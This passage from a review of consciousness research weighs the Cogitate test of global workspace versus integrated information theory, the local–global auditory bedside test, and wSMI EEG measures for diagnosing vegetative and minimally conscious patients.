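In the intracranial recordings, prefrontal cortex carried information about category only from about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the image appeared. At the back of the brain, this information lasted about as long as the image. The brief prefrontal signal is good evidence for GNWT, since it came at roughly the predicted time and did not depend on relevance. However, it is not entirely independent of the task, because someone looking for a particular letter has to notice that a face is not a letter, although they don't need to tell a face from an object. Ferrante and colleagues accept that they could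 not rule out some remaining effect of the task on the category information.

Orientation is a cleaner test because it never mattered to the task, and GNWT did badly on it. The intracranial data were five to nine times more probable if prefrontal cortex carried no information about face orientation than if it carried some. The MEG result was barely above chance, and the signal may have leaked from areas further back. Prefrontal cortex also showed no sign of which particular face or object people were looking at. Yet participants could presumably see which face it was and which way it was turned.

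The protocol explicitly predicted that orientation would be decodable from prefrontal cortex. This counts against the reply a workspace theorist could make, that these details were visible but never entered the workspace, like the labels on the bottles in Dehaene's talk. Another possibility is that prefrontal neurons carry orientation in a pattern too fine for the electrodes to detect. The electrodes did pick up category, but that doesn't show they could pick up all content. The consortium raises a third possibility, that prefrontal cortex broadcasts only abstract content such as categories. GNWT would then have to explain how people become conscious of the rest. Other parts of the workspace network might broadcast it, and the consortium acknowledges that this revision would leave the theory's computational core intact.

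Adding prefrontal signals to those from the back of the brain did not improve the classifiers. IIT had predicted this, but the result does not count against GNWT, because GNWT holds that workspace neurons pass information on without adding any.

### Why a disappearing image should cause ignition

The second prediction concerned how an experience lasts. In the version of GNWT that Melloni and colleagues tested, ignition does not continue for as long as a person sees something. It occurs when the brain has to update its internal model of the world:

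1. An image appears that the model did not predict. Ignition follows 0.3 to 0.5 seconds later and updates the model.
2. While the image stays the same, the model predicts it correctly. Prefrontal activity returns to baseline, and temporary changes in the strength of synapses preserve the content.
3. The image vanishes, and the model is wrong again. A second ignition replaces the image with a blank screen.

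A person's experience of the image can therefore be continuous even though the ignitions are brief. IIT instead identifies the experience with the state of the network, so activity at the back of the brain should last as long as the experience.

By varying the duration of the images, the researchers could separate these accounts. They compared activity in three windows, in which the theories predicted the following, counting in seconds from the appearance of the image:

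| Duration of the image | GNWT: prefrontal cortex active | IIT: back of the brain active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.8–1.0 | In none of the three windows |
| 1.0 s | 1.3–1.5 | 0.8–1.0 |
| 1.5 s | 1.8–2.0 | 0.8–1.0 and 1.3–1.5 |

The intracranial recordings included 655 prefrontal electrodes in 31 patients. At 123 of them, high gamma activity rose when an image appeared. No electrode showed the predicted combination of one response when the image appeared and another when it disappeared. At every prefrontal electrode, the data were more than three times as probable under a model without that combination. When the researchers searched more freely, they found one electrode in the inferior frontal sulcus that responded at both moments, but after only 0.15 seconds, earlier than the theory predicts.

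Patterns of activity across prefrontal electrodes likewise distinguished faces from objects after the images appeared but not after they disappeared, even when the images were relevant to the task.

The results met IIT's criterion, though narrowly in one respect, because only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image was visible. These included eight of the 53 that responded selectively to faces. Information about the orientation of faces also faded there after half a second, even when the image stayed on the screen for longer.

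### Could the recordings have missed it?

Weak measurement is not a good general explanation of the missing response, because many of the same prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when the image appeared. The analysis could also detect the predicted combination, as it did at ten electrodes in visual cortex. The researchers found no second prefrontal ignition when they tried earlier time windows, selected the most informative electrodes or aligned the data on the moment the image disappeared.

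The MEG results are a little less conclusive. Alpha activity in several areas, including the workspace network's anterior cingulate cortex, did change both after an image appeared and after it disappeared. But the result depended on how the researchers set up the analysis, and the signal may have come from further back in the brain.

A better defence is that participants may not have noticed the disappearance. They were looking for targets, and the end of an image didn't help them find any. The protocol allowed for this by predicting a second ignition "if this offset is consciously detected", and elsewhere said only that ignition would "possibly" occur then. If participants noticed one disappearance in five, the average response would be about a fifth as large as if they noticed every one, and the analysis might have missed it.

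The researchers did not ask participants about disappearances, so this defence is hard to refute, but it is also hard to accept without evidence, because a large image in the centre of gaze gave way to a blank screen. The consortium reasonably calls that a clear change in what people experienced. Under the preregistered criteria, moreover, GNWT would be challenged if prefrontal cortex did not respond at both moments. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), who include Naccache, now write in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that ignition at offset is "not a direct prediction" of the theory, because it depends on awareness of the offset.

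The 2026 protocol also changes the account of what happens between ignitions. In the 2023 protocol, the workspace fell silent while the image stayed in view, but now it actively maintains the content for as long as the person is conscious of it. This change makes the second ignition less important, but the new account fits the 2025 results poorly in another way, because prefrontal information about category had disappeared after about 0.4 seconds.

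### Synchrony depended on the measure

GNWT's third prediction was that prefrontal cortex would briefly synchronise with the visual areas that represent what a person is seeing, in the gamma or beta band, between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds after the image appears. For a face, these would be the areas that respond to faces. IIT predicted sustained gamma synchrony between those areas and the early visual areas V1 and V2.

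The preregistered measure of phase synchrony was pairwise phase consistency (PPC). The researchers also explored dynamic functional connectivity (DFC), which tests whether the strength of activity at two sites rises and falls together. For fMRI, they tested whether the link between a visual area's activity and activity elsewhere was stronger for faces than for objects. The results for prefrontal cortex were:

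| Measure | Recording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPC | Intracranial | No content-specific synchrony in the predicted window |
| PPC | MEG | Early synchrony at 2–25 Hz, but none in the gamma band |
| DFC | Intracranial | Gamma-band connectivity in the predicted window, for faces and objects |
| DFC | MEG | Brief connectivity below 25 Hz, for faces only |
| Connectivity with visual areas | fMRI | Present for faces in the inferior frontal gyrus, absent for objects |

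GNWT failed by the preregistered measure. The early MEG synchrony does not support the theory, because most of it came from the ordinary response to the image, which can look like synchrony at low frequencies. The evidence against intracranial synchrony was modest, though, since the data were only 2.6 to 5.3 times as probable without synchrony as with it.

Conduction delays could also have hidden gamma synchrony, as Gaillard and colleagues suspected in 2009. But their study found beta synchrony after visible words, and the consortium's intracranial analysis also covered that band. One difference is that Gaillard's patients had to judge every word, whereas the consortium's images were irrelevant to the task.

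The exploratory result is more encouraging for GNWT. It remained after the researchers removed the average response to the image, and connectivity between face-selective sites and the inferior frontal gyrus appeared whether or not the images were relevant. It does not establish a broadcast, because a third area could drive activity in both regions and the measure does not show which area sends information. Face-selective sites are also more active when people see faces, which could make any link to other areas easier to detect on those trials. Another laboratory should preregister the power-based measure and test it on new patients.

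IIT did no better. It predicted sustained gamma-band synchrony with V1 and V2, but the observed synchrony was brief and occurred at low frequencies.

### How the theorists read the results

Dehaene, replying for GNWT, took the brief prefrontal response at onset and the exploratory connectivity results as confirming the theory. According to *No Support Beyond Reach*, he attributed the unfavourable results to where the electrodes were placed and how coarse their signals were. He also questioned the assumption, which all parties had made in advance, that participants experienced each image for as long as it was on the screen.

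IIT's proponents took the results as evidence that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness and that neither prefrontal cortex nor a global broadcast is necessary. They attributed the missing synchrony to sparse electrodes in V1 and V2 and suggested that it might occur at lower frequencies. They also objected that the analysis included electrodes without sustained activity, contrary to the preregistered plan.

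Electrode placement is a more plausible explanation for IIT's negative results than for GNWT's, because the researchers had 12 electrodes in V1 and V2 for the synchrony analysis but 472 in prefrontal cortex. But the study doesn't show that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness, as IIT's proponents claim. The researchers neither switched off prefrontal cortex nor compared seen with unseen images, and visual areas may respond even to images that people don't see.

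Dehaene's doubt about duration would also weaken both theories. If people stopped experiencing the longer images before the images disappeared, GNWT would have no reason to predict a second ignition. But then the activity at the back of the brain, which lasted as long as the image, would have outlasted the experience, and IIT would lose its main success.

Ferrante and colleagues give no overall verdict. They acknowledge that their approach may track the processing of a stimulus more than consciousness of it, and that they had no recordings from single neurons. They also point out that researchers have no agreed way to combine results from different measures, so readers who weight the predictions differently can reach different conclusions from the same data.

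### Monkeys, mice and the open data

Gibbons and colleagues plan to record single neurons in monkeys and mice that see or hear clear stimuli, some of them irrelevant to the animals' task. On some trials, they will disturb activity in the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in monkeys and light that silences neurons in mice. GNWT predicts that this will change how accurately a classifier can identify the stimulus from parietal activity in monkeys, and reduce its accuracy in mice. IIT predicts that parietal and sensory areas will still carry information about the stimulus.

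This is a stronger test than recording alone, because it can show whether prefrontal cortex affects other areas. However, the mouse results would satisfy both theories' criteria if silencing prefrontal cortex made the parietal classifier less accurate but left it above chance. Such a drop could also mean the mouse had stopped paying attention. On timing, GNWT can pass with responses at onset alone, since the protocol records only a "weak theoretical commitment" to responses at offset.

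The consortium has also made its human data public. Seedat, Lepauvre and colleagues (2025) describe the intracranial recordings in *Open multi-center intracranial electroencephalography dataset with task probing conscious visual perception*, and *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception* covers the fMRI data. Liu, Ferrante and colleagues (2026) released the remaining data, from MEG and EEG, in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*. They wrote in May 2026 that the data had so far been used to test the collaboration's core predictions, and they invited others to use them for new questions.

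One such question is whether the images produced a P3b. The researchers recorded EEG together with MEG, but the 2025 study did not report the EEG results. The released data come from 100 people, each of whom saw 640 irrelevant images. Averaging over 640 trials would reduce background activity of 10 microvolts to about 0.4, so even a small P3b should be detectable. The same recordings could show whether an image's disappearance produces a P3b.

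## The local–global sound test at the bedside

The participants in the Cogitate experiment were all awake and aware, but in hospitals, doctors often need to know whether a patient is conscious at all. Patients in a *vegetative state*, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes but show no purposeful behaviour. Patients in a *minimally conscious state* show some purposeful behaviour, such as steadily following a moving object with their eyes. Doctors easily confuse the two. *Event related potentials elicited by violations of auditory regularities* (Faugeras, Rohaut and colleagues, 2012) cites a study of 44 patients whom medical teams had diagnosed as vegetative. A standardised examination showed that 18 of them were minimally conscious.

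In *Neural signature of the conscious processing of auditory regularities* (2009), Bekinschtein, Dehaene and colleagues designed a bedside test of consciousness that requires no speech or movement from the patient. It measures whether a change in a pattern of sounds evokes a late brain response resembling the P3b. The test thus uses a marker of being conscious of something in particular, here the change in the pattern, as evidence that the patient is conscious at all.

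### Two rules in one series of sounds

The test uses a low sound, A, and a high sound, B. Patients hear them in sequences of five that last 650 ms. The first four sounds are the same, and the fifth either matches them (AAAAA) or differs (AAAAB).

In some blocks, 80 percent of the sequences are AAAAA and 20 percent are AAAAB. In others, the proportions are reversed. Each block begins with 20 to 30 repetitions of the usual sequence, so that listeners can learn what to expect. A sequence can therefore violate a *local* rule, that the fifth sound matches the previous four, or a *global* rule, that the whole sequence is the usual one for the block:

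| Sequence | Where AAAAA is usual | Where AAAAB is usual |
|---|---|---|
| AAAAA | No violation | Global violation only |
| AAAAB | Local and global violation | Local violation only |

The most informative case is AAAAA in a block of mostly AAAAB. Five identical sounds surprise only a listener who has learned to expect a different sound at the end.

In the healthy people tested by Faugeras and colleagues, a local violation produced a *mismatch negativity*, an early negative wave that comes from the auditory cortex, 124–184 ms after the fifth sound began. A P3a followed at 232–368 ms. A global violation produced a longer response, from 284 to 660 ms, which began as a P3a and continued as a P3b. Researchers call the difference between globally rare and globally usual sequences the *global effect*:

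Global effect = ½ {[AAAAB(rare) − AAAAA(usual)] + [AAAAA(rare) − AAAAB(usual)]}

If the final B evokes the same mismatch response in both kinds of block, the sum adds that response once and subtracts it once, so it cancels.

The argument that the global effect requires consciousness depends on how long the brain must hold information. To detect a local violation, the brain only has to compare a sound with others from the previous half second. To detect a global violation, it has to remember a whole sequence and compare it with sequences that began two or more seconds apart. According to workspace theory, the brain can actively maintain information for that long only if the information is conscious.

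### Healthy listeners and the first eight patients

Bekinschtein and colleagues tested this with healthy participants. Those who counted the rare sequences all showed the global effect. Among those who listened without instructions, only people who could later describe the global rule showed it. When participants had to concentrate on a visual task, the local effect remained, but the global effect disappeared and they could not report the rule afterwards. *How Does the Extraction of Local and Global Auditory Regularities Vary*, a later study using magnetic recordings, also found the local response, at about 100–130 ms, in people absorbed in a difficult visual task (76 to 80 percent correct).

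However, the visual task may have removed the global effect by using up attention and memory, rather than by making people unaware of the rule. Faugeras and colleagues argue that unconscious patients provide the missing comparison, because they have no competing task. Bekinschtein and colleagues tested eight patients in 2009. Three of the four minimally conscious patients showed the global effect, and none of the four vegetative patients did. This result is suggestive, but the sample is very small. If the effect had nothing to do with the diagnosis, all three positive results would fall among the minimally conscious patients 7 percent of the time.

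Patients are also an imperfect comparison, since brain damage can impair hearing and memory as well as consciousness. In the larger study by Faugeras and colleagues, even the supposedly automatic mismatch response was missing in most vegetative patients. The researchers accept that these patients probably have perceptual deficits too, so a missing global effect might reflect damage to earlier stages of hearing.

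### What a positive or negative result means

Faugeras and colleagues made 100 recordings of patients who could not communicate. They discarded 33 for poor signal quality and two because the patients were sedated. The other 65 came from 49 patients, some of whom they tested several times. Some patients were vegetative, some were minimally conscious, and a careful examination had shown others to be conscious.

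| Group | Recordings | Mismatch negativity | Global effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Conscious patients | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Minimally conscious patients | 28 | 9 | 4 |
| Vegetative patients | 24 | 6 | 2 |

*Sensitivity* is the proportion of conscious people whom a test identifies. If minimally conscious patients count as conscious, the test identified 11 of 41, or 27 percent. *Specificity* is the proportion of unconscious people for whom the test is negative. If all the vegetative patients were unconscious, the specificity was 22 of 24, or 92 percent. With so few recordings, the true figure could plausibly be from 73 to 99 percent.

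Faugeras and colleagues think that the two vegetative patients with a global effect were conscious during the recording, because both showed clear behavioural signs of consciousness within four days. Reclassifying them raises the specificity to 100 percent. Their interpretation is plausible but not conclusive, since a patient can recover consciousness between a recording and the next examination. Two of the 20 vegetative patients without a global effect also recovered within a week. It is also hard to see what would count as a false positive if later recovery confirms a positive result, while failure to recover could mean that the patient has since deteriorated.

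A negative result is weak evidence that a patient is unconscious, because the test was negative for almost half the patients known to be conscious. To show the global effect, a patient has to hear the sounds, understand the instructions, remember the usual sequence and keep paying attention for several minutes. A conscious patient with severe language or memory problems can fail at any of these steps.

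Various brain recordings have found signs of consciousness in roughly 15 percent of patients diagnosed as vegetative. If 15 percent are in fact conscious, then with the sensitivity and specificity above, a positive result raises the probability that a patient is conscious from 15 to 36 percent, and a negative result lowers it to 12 percent. If the two disputed patients were conscious, a positive result would be much stronger evidence of consciousness.

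The test is most useful for patients who may be conscious but can hardly move. Faugeras and colleagues describe two people almost completely paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain. One of them could voluntarily only bend the neck slightly to the side. Both showed a clear global effect, which confirmed that they were conscious.

It is less certain that the positive results in patients were P3bs. Faugeras and colleagues found no significant P3b in the averaged recordings of conscious patients, even when they searched for its typical pattern across the scalp. Brain injury may have made its timing and position vary between patients, but if so, the argument linking the patients' responses to the P3b in healthy people is weaker.

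A much larger study by King and colleagues in 2013 used classifiers to distinguish rare from usual sequences on single trials. According to *Computational predictive processing models of consciousness*, they tested 70 vegetative, 65 minimally conscious and 23 conscious patients. They measured performance as the probability that a classifier would score a randomly chosen rare sequence higher than a randomly chosen usual one, so chance was 50 percent. For the global rule, average performance was 50.2 percent in vegetative patients, 51.7 percent in minimally conscious patients and 56.2 percent in conscious patients. The last two were significantly above chance. For the local rule, vegetative and minimally conscious patients did not differ significantly.

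The pattern fits the theory, but the two groups that doctors most need to tell apart differed by only 1.5 percentage points. Doctors can infer little about any particular patient from such a small difference between averages, although a few patients with strong responses could account for most of it.

### Does the global effect predict recovery?

In *Auditory Event-Related “Global Effect” Predicts Recovery of Overt Consciousness* (2021), Perez, Valente and colleagues analysed ten years of tests at the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris. They had usable recordings from 309 patients. The global effect appeared in 52 percent of those who could already communicate, 23 percent of minimally conscious patients and 23 percent of vegetative patients.

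The test therefore did not distinguish vegetative from minimally conscious patients. By the same calculation as before, its sensitivity was 28 percent and its specificity 77 percent. A positive result was only 1.2 times as likely in a patient with behavioural signs of consciousness as in one without them, compared with 3.2 times in the 2012 study.

Part of the increase in positive results among vegetative patients may come from the analysis. Perez and colleagues accepted weaker statistical evidence than Faugeras and colleagues had (*p* < 0.05 instead of *p* ≤ 0.01). They also accepted any sufficiently strong difference from 200 ms onwards, positive or negative, anywhere on the scalp. If a patient had several recordings, one positive result was enough. These choices help find patients who are conscious only some of the time, but they also produce more false positives.

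Perez and colleagues offer a different explanation. They think some vegetative patients are conscious but cannot show it, and that the behaviour that defines the minimally conscious state shows only that parts of the cortex work. Following an object with the eyes, for instance, might not require consciousness. They may well be right, but then researchers can no longer measure the test's accuracy against the behavioural diagnosis, and they have no independent way to tell which of these patients were conscious.

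Patients' later recovery offers a partial check on the test. Six months later, the researchers telephoned relatives and learned the outcomes of 236 patients, 93 of whom had died. Of the 40 survivors who had shown a global effect, 32 (80 percent) had recovered consciousness, compared with 60 of the 103 survivors who had not shown one (58 percent). Recovery was therefore more common among survivors with a positive result, but most survivors with a negative result also recovered.

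The behavioural examination did about as well. Among survivors who were not vegetative at the first examination, 79 percent recovered. The examination identified 89 percent of those who recovered, while the global effect identified 35 percent. But the behavioural examination requires expert examiners, whereas software could run the sound test automatically.

The prediction also depended heavily on patients who could already communicate when they took the test. Without them, the global effect no longer significantly predicted recovery (*p* = 0.26). Perez and colleagues reply that the remaining group was too small, and calculate that the same trend in three times as many patients would have been significant. The calculation assumes the trend is real, which a larger study would have to establish. They also point out that even the communicating patients had been hard to recognise as conscious,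 so their later, obvious consciousness was an improvement in behaviour. If so, the test detected consciousness these patients already had and did not predict its return.

These results might have been distorted if doctors had withdrawn treatment more often from patients without a global effect. The data show no sign of this, since 39.4 percent of patients died in each group. However, including the deaths weakened the prediction (*p* = 0.07). Of the 26 patients who died after showing a global effect, at least 18 died after doctors withdrew life support, so nobody knows whether those patients would have recovered.

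### Responses during coma and sleep

In 2015, Athina Tzovara and colleagues challenged the claim that the global effect requires consciousness. They gave the test to 24 comatose patients on the first day after cardiac arrest, when awareness of sounds is extremely unlikely. In five of them, a classifier could distinguish responses to rare sequences from responses to usual ones. Pelentritou, Cataldi and colleagues (2024), in *Complex auditory regularity processing across levels of consciousness in coma*, describe this result and note that the same method succeeded in only two of 10 healthy people who listened passively and four of 11 who did an active task.

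If each patient had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of five or more false positives among 24 patients would be less than 1 percent, so luck is a poor explanation. But a method that misses most healthy people who are doing the task may not be measuring the P3b that Bekinschtein and colleagues described.

In reply, Naccache and colleagues questioned whether the patients' brains had detected whole sequences or only simpler statistical regularities. The test's design makes the second explanation plausible, because Bs make up only 4 percent of all sounds in a block where AAAAA is usual, but 16 percent where AAAAB is usual. A brain that only tracks how common each sound is should therefore react more strongly to a B in the first kind of block, and the mismatch responses will not quite cancel. If they are 3 microvolts in the first kind of block and 2 in the second, half a microvolt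 remains after averaging and looks like a global effect.

Faugeras and colleagues found something like this in healthy people. Their global effect included a brief difference before the late response, with the timing and scalp pattern of a mismatch response. Clinical analyses exclude this early difference by starting 200 ms or more after the fifth sound. But the P3a to a local violation falls partly within that later period, and it can occur without consciousness. If the P3a is also larger when B is rarer, some of it will remain in the global effect.

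The reply weakens Tzovara's challenge, but it also casts doubt on positive results in vegetative patients, especially when the analysis does not require a P3b. It would help to analyse separately the response to AAAAA in blocks where AAAAB is the usual sequence, because AAAAA contains no rare sound.

Pelentritou and colleagues have registered a plan to repeat the coma experiment with 30 patients on the first day after cardiac arrest and, where possible, on the second. They expect to find responses to the global rule even in deeply unconscious patients, with stronger responses in those whose condition is less severe. Their sample-size calculation assumes that no positive results would occur by chance, so one or two positives would be weak evidence. Because the blocks have the same structure as before, a successful replication would not show whether the brain had detected sequences or rare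 sounds.

By contrast, when Strauss and colleagues played the test to healthy people in 2015, the late global response disappeared during sleep, while part of the local response remained. Recordings from rats in *Automatic Sensory Predictions* also showed larger responses to unexpected tones than to expected ones in both REM and non-REM sleep. The sleep findings support the link between the global effect and conscious processing, but they have the same limitation as the distraction experiment. Sleepers are cut off from their surroundings and cannot follow instructions, so they may lack attention to the sounds as well as awareness of them.

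### Reliability in one person

A bedside test has to work in individuals, not only in group averages. All eight healthy people tested by Faugeras and colleagues showed the global effect, but if only 70 percent of healthy people showed it, all eight people in a sample that size would still do so about 6 percent of the time. In 2016, Gabriel and colleagues questioned how well the effect replicates in individuals and how much it depends on the statistical method.

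*Assessing MMN and P3b reliably within-participant* later raised the same concern. It tested 15 healthy people with the local–global test and with separate traditional tests for the mismatch negativity and the P3b. All 15 showed a clear local effect, but the P3b was less dependable than expected in both the local–global test and the traditional one. According to Rutiku (2024), this may explain why P3b tests miss so many conscious patients. If healthy people who can follow the instructions do not always produce a detectable P3b, its absence in a patient with a brain injury is even harder to interpret.

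### Counting the rare sequences

At the start of each block, a recorded voice asks patients to count the rare sequences in their heads. Patients report nothing during the recording, but counting is a task, and experiments without a report suggest that much of the P3b depends on having a task. The global effect may therefore show that a patient is counting rather than that the patient has become conscious of a change.

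This matters less for a state-level test. A patient who understands a spoken request, remembers it and counts unusual sequences for several minutes is very probably conscious, whichever of these activities produces the wave. Perez and colleagues make this argument, and say that researchers on both sides of the dispute agree that a P3b requires conscious processing, even if the wave comes after conscious access. That overstates the agreement, because Silverstein and colleagues reported a P3b to rare words that participants could not detect. The inference also requires evidence that the patient was counting, and a late difference in the brain's response to two kinds of sequence is not enough to show that.

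Faugeras and colleagues looked for separate evidence that patients were following the sequences. In healthy people, the voltage at the top of the head drifts negative during the first four sounds, apparently because they are waiting for the fifth. Among the patients, only the group with this drift showed a global effect on average. But the drift also appeared in nine of the 24 recordings from vegetative patients, and across individual recordings it was not significantly associated with the global effect. The drift may therefore reflect simple anticipation of the next sound that needs no awareness of the rule.

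Removing the instruction would make the test fairer to patients who cannot understand speech, but people without a task may not notice the global rule. *Pupil dilation response elicited by violations of auditory regularities* describes experiments that measured pupil size instead of EEG in healthy people. When participants counted the rare sequences, their pupils widened more after a global violation. When they just listened, this happened only in those who had discovered the rule themselves. A negative result without instructions could therefore come from a conscious person who never worked out the pattern.

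### Use in hospitals today

Several specialised centres now routinely include responses to sounds when they assess patients who cannot communicate. But patients move and intensive-care equipment produces electrical noise, so Perez and colleagues had to discard a third of their 601 recordings, almost the same proportion as in the 2012 study. Researchers are still changing the test. *Concurrent Assessment of Sequential Auditory Event‐Related Potentials* (2026) presents a version with paired sounds that is meant to show at which stage a patient's processing fails, from the first response to a sound to deliberate attention.

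A positive result can change how doctors see a patient. Perez and colleagues mention a young person who appeared vegetative after fat droplets blocked blood vessels in the brain. The patient showed a global effect, and less than two months later was fully conscious and able to think and move independently. But many conscious patients show no global effect, so specialists recommend combining several tests, including measures of information sharing in the EEG, such as wSMI, that do not depend on a patient's ability to count.

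## Information sharing in the EEG and the difference between state and content

Weighted symbolic mutual information (wSMI) measures how much the shape of the EEG signal at one electrode reveals about its shape at another. King, Sitt and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Information Sharing in the Brain Indexes Consciousness in Noncommunicative Patients* because workspace theory links consciousness to information that distant areas share. If the theory is right, patients who are awake but unconscious should show less sharing.

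### From voltages to shapes

The calculation starts by ranking three voltage readings from one electrode, separated by a fixed lag. Readings of 2, 9 and 5 microvolts become the symbol 1-3-2, for lowest, highest, middle. Readings of 20, 90 and 50 microvolts give the same symbol, so the size of the signal has no direct effect. Three readings can be ordered in six ways, which gives six possible symbols. Repeating this step throughout a recording turns the signal into a long string of symbols.

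Researchers do the same for a second electrode and count how often each of the 36 possible pairs of symbols occurs at the same time. If *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are the frequencies of symbols *x* and *y* at the two electrodes, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the frequency of the pair, then

wSMI = Σ *w*(*x*, *y*) *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

where the sum covers all 36 pairs. The ratio compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if the signals were unrelated. If all symbols are equally common, chance is 1/36, or 2.8 percent. A pair that occurs 6 percent of the time then adds about 0.07 bits.

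The weight *w* discounts common sources, which produce the same shape at several electrodes, or an upside-down copy at electrodes on the other side of the source. It is therefore 0 for identical symbols and for upside-down pairs such as 1-3-2 and 3-1-2, and 1 for the other 24 pairs.

An invented example shows the effect of the weights. Suppose that all six symbols are equally common at both electrodes:

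| Relation of the second electrode to the first | Mutual information without weights | wSMI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Half the time, a fixed rule turns each symbol into a different one that is not its upside-down copy | 0.64 bits | 0.80 bits |
| Half the time, an exact copy | 0.64 bits | −0.33 bits |

The last value is negative because copying makes all the other pairs rarer than chance, and 24 of those pairs still count. So a common source can lower wSMI rather than having no effect on it. MNE's *Compute connectivity using weighted symbolic mutual information (wSMI)*, a guide to a software package for brain recordings, attributes small negative values to noise or a lack of information. The effect of a common source matters in patients, because a strong slow wave that spreads across the scalp might lower wSMI without any change in how brain areas communicate. To reduce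 this problem, researchers first subtract the activity of neighbouring electrodes from each electrode's signal.

The lag between readings determines which frequencies they can follow. With a lag of 32 ms, the three readings can follow waves up to about 1/(3 × 0.032), or 10 Hz. Researchers filter out faster waves beforehand because readings this far apart would misrepresent them. *Cortical dynamics and subcortical signatures of motor-language coupling in Parkinson's disease* gives a range of 1–11 Hz for a lag of 32 ms and 11–40 Hz for a lag of 4 ms. Most of the clinical evidence concerns the theta band (4–8 Hz), which requires the longer lag.

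wSMI cannot show which area sends information and which receives it. The weights also remove only signals that spread passively through the head, so wSMI can still be high if the thalamus drives two cortical areas that respond differently and exchange nothing.

### Less sharing in vegetative patients

King and colleagues used 181 recordings made during the local–global test. *Questioning the dichotomy between vegetative state and minimally conscious state* reports that 75 came from vegetative patients and 68 from minimally conscious ones. The vegetative group had significantly lower wSMI, mainly over the centre and back of the head. The difference was clearest between electrodes far apart, as workspace theory would predict.

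Sitt, King and colleagues (2014), in *Large scale screening of neural signatures of consciousness in patients*, then compared 92 EEG measures. The group sizes match the 2013 study's exactly, so this was apparently a new analysis of the same recordings, not an independent replication. It also included 24 recordings from clearly conscious brain-injured patients and 14 from healthy people.

The table shows how well some of the measures separated the groups. Each figure is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen recording from the more conscious group has a higher value (or lower, for delta power) than one from the less conscious group, so a measure that can't separate the groups would score 50.

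| Measure | Vegetative or minimally conscious | Vegetative or conscious |
|---|---|---|
| wSMI in the theta band | 74 | 78 |
| Alpha power (8–13 Hz) | 72 | 85 |
| Permutation entropy in the theta band | 72 | 83 |
| Delta power (1–4 Hz) | 69 | 81 |
| Global effect, found by a classifier | 62 | 81 |

Theta wSMI came first in the harder comparison, but only by two points, and each figure in that column is uncertain by four or five. It came last of the five measures in the easier comparison. Alpha power and permutation entropy, which measures how unpredictable a signal's symbols are, can be calculated from a single electrode. The results therefore show that the EEG contains information about a patient's state, but give little reason to think that sharing between areas is what matters. The P3b, analysed by the usual averaging, did not separate vegetative from minimally conscious patients.

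A classifier that used all the measures reached 78 percent in the harder comparison, against 71 percent for one that used only the measure that performed best in its training data. The classifier with all the measures labelled 52 of the 68 minimally conscious recordings correctly and 50 of the 75 vegetative ones. If 15 percent of patients diagnosed as vegetative are in fact conscious, and their EEG resembles that of minimally conscious patients, a positive result raises the probability that such a patient is conscious from 15 to 29 percent, and a negative result lowers it to 6 percent. The negative result is more informative than a missing global effect, which lowered the same probability only to 12 percent.

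Some of the apparent misclassifications may be correct. Among vegetative patients whose EEG resembled that of minimally conscious patients, 11 of the 23 with a known outcome showed signs of consciousness within six weeks, compared with 11 of the 50 whose EEG resembled that of other vegetative patients (*p* = 0.025). The behavioural examination at the time of the recording did not predict who would recover. However, the patient recordings came from only 113 people, some of whom contributed several, so the evidence is weaker than if each recording had come from a different person.

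The Institut du Cerveau in Paris, where several of the researchers worked, presented the wSMI results as support for global workspace theory. But the information sharing that vegetative patients lacked was mostly at the back of the head, and *Questioning the dichotomy* points out that this fits theories that place consciousness in loops within posterior networks. Sitt and colleagues instead connect it to the precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex, which are hubs for long-distance connections. Scalp recordings from badly damaged brains don't locate activity precisely enough to decide between these interpretations.

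### Damage, drowsiness and sounds

Vegetative patients may have more extensive brain damage than minimally conscious ones. Dead tissue shares no information, so wSMI could be low because of the damage whether or not the patient is conscious. Sitt and colleagues found that neither the cause of the injury (such as trauma or lack of oxygen) nor the time since it happened made a significant difference to any of the measures. That is reassuring, but the cause of an injury is a poor guide to its extent, since two patients whose brains lacked oxygen may have lost very different amounts of cortex.

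Drowsiness could also explain the difference between the groups, since delta waves increase in sleep and the vegetative patients scored slightly lower for arousal. The results hardly changed when the researchers repeated the analysis with 52 vegetative and 32 minimally conscious recordings that had the same arousal score, all from patients who opened their eyes only when stimulated. But the score is coarse, and examiners gave it before the recording, so a patient could have fallen asleep during the half hour that followed.

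The patients were also listening to sounds, and a minimally conscious patient might attend to them and try to count, which could raise wSMI. This is plausible because, according to *Motor-system dynamics during naturalistic reading of action narratives*, wSMI follows several kinds of higher cognition in awake people and distinguishes more from less proficient bilinguals while they process stories. All of those people are conscious, so wSMI must reflect more than whether someone is conscious. In patients, the difference in wSMI might reflect what conscious people do with sounds, which is the same problem that no-report experiments raised for the P3b.

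### Other patients and another hospital

In *Robust EEG-based cross-site and cross-protocol classification of states of consciousness*, Engemann, Raimondo and colleagues (2018) tested whether the results hold for new patients. They analysed 327 recordings from 268 patients in Paris and Liège. Their classifier used 28 measures and pooled the outputs of about 2,000 decision trees. They trained it on 142 recordings from Paris and tested it on 107 later ones from the same hospital. They then trained it on all the Paris data and tested it on 78 recordings from Liège, made while patients rested with no sounds playing.

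The combined classifier reached 73 percent on the new Paris recordings (95 percent confidence interval 63 to 82) and 78 percent on those from Liège (66 to 89). It labelled 62 of 66 healthy people as minimally conscious rather than vegetative, which is the better of the two labels for a conscious person. It gave the same label to two patients in Liège who had seemed vegetative at the bedside but had followed instructions in an fMRI scanner. It performed reasonably well with sixteen electrodes. Removing all the responses to sounds, including the P3b and the global effect, lowered its performance on the new Paris recordings only from 73 to 71 percent.

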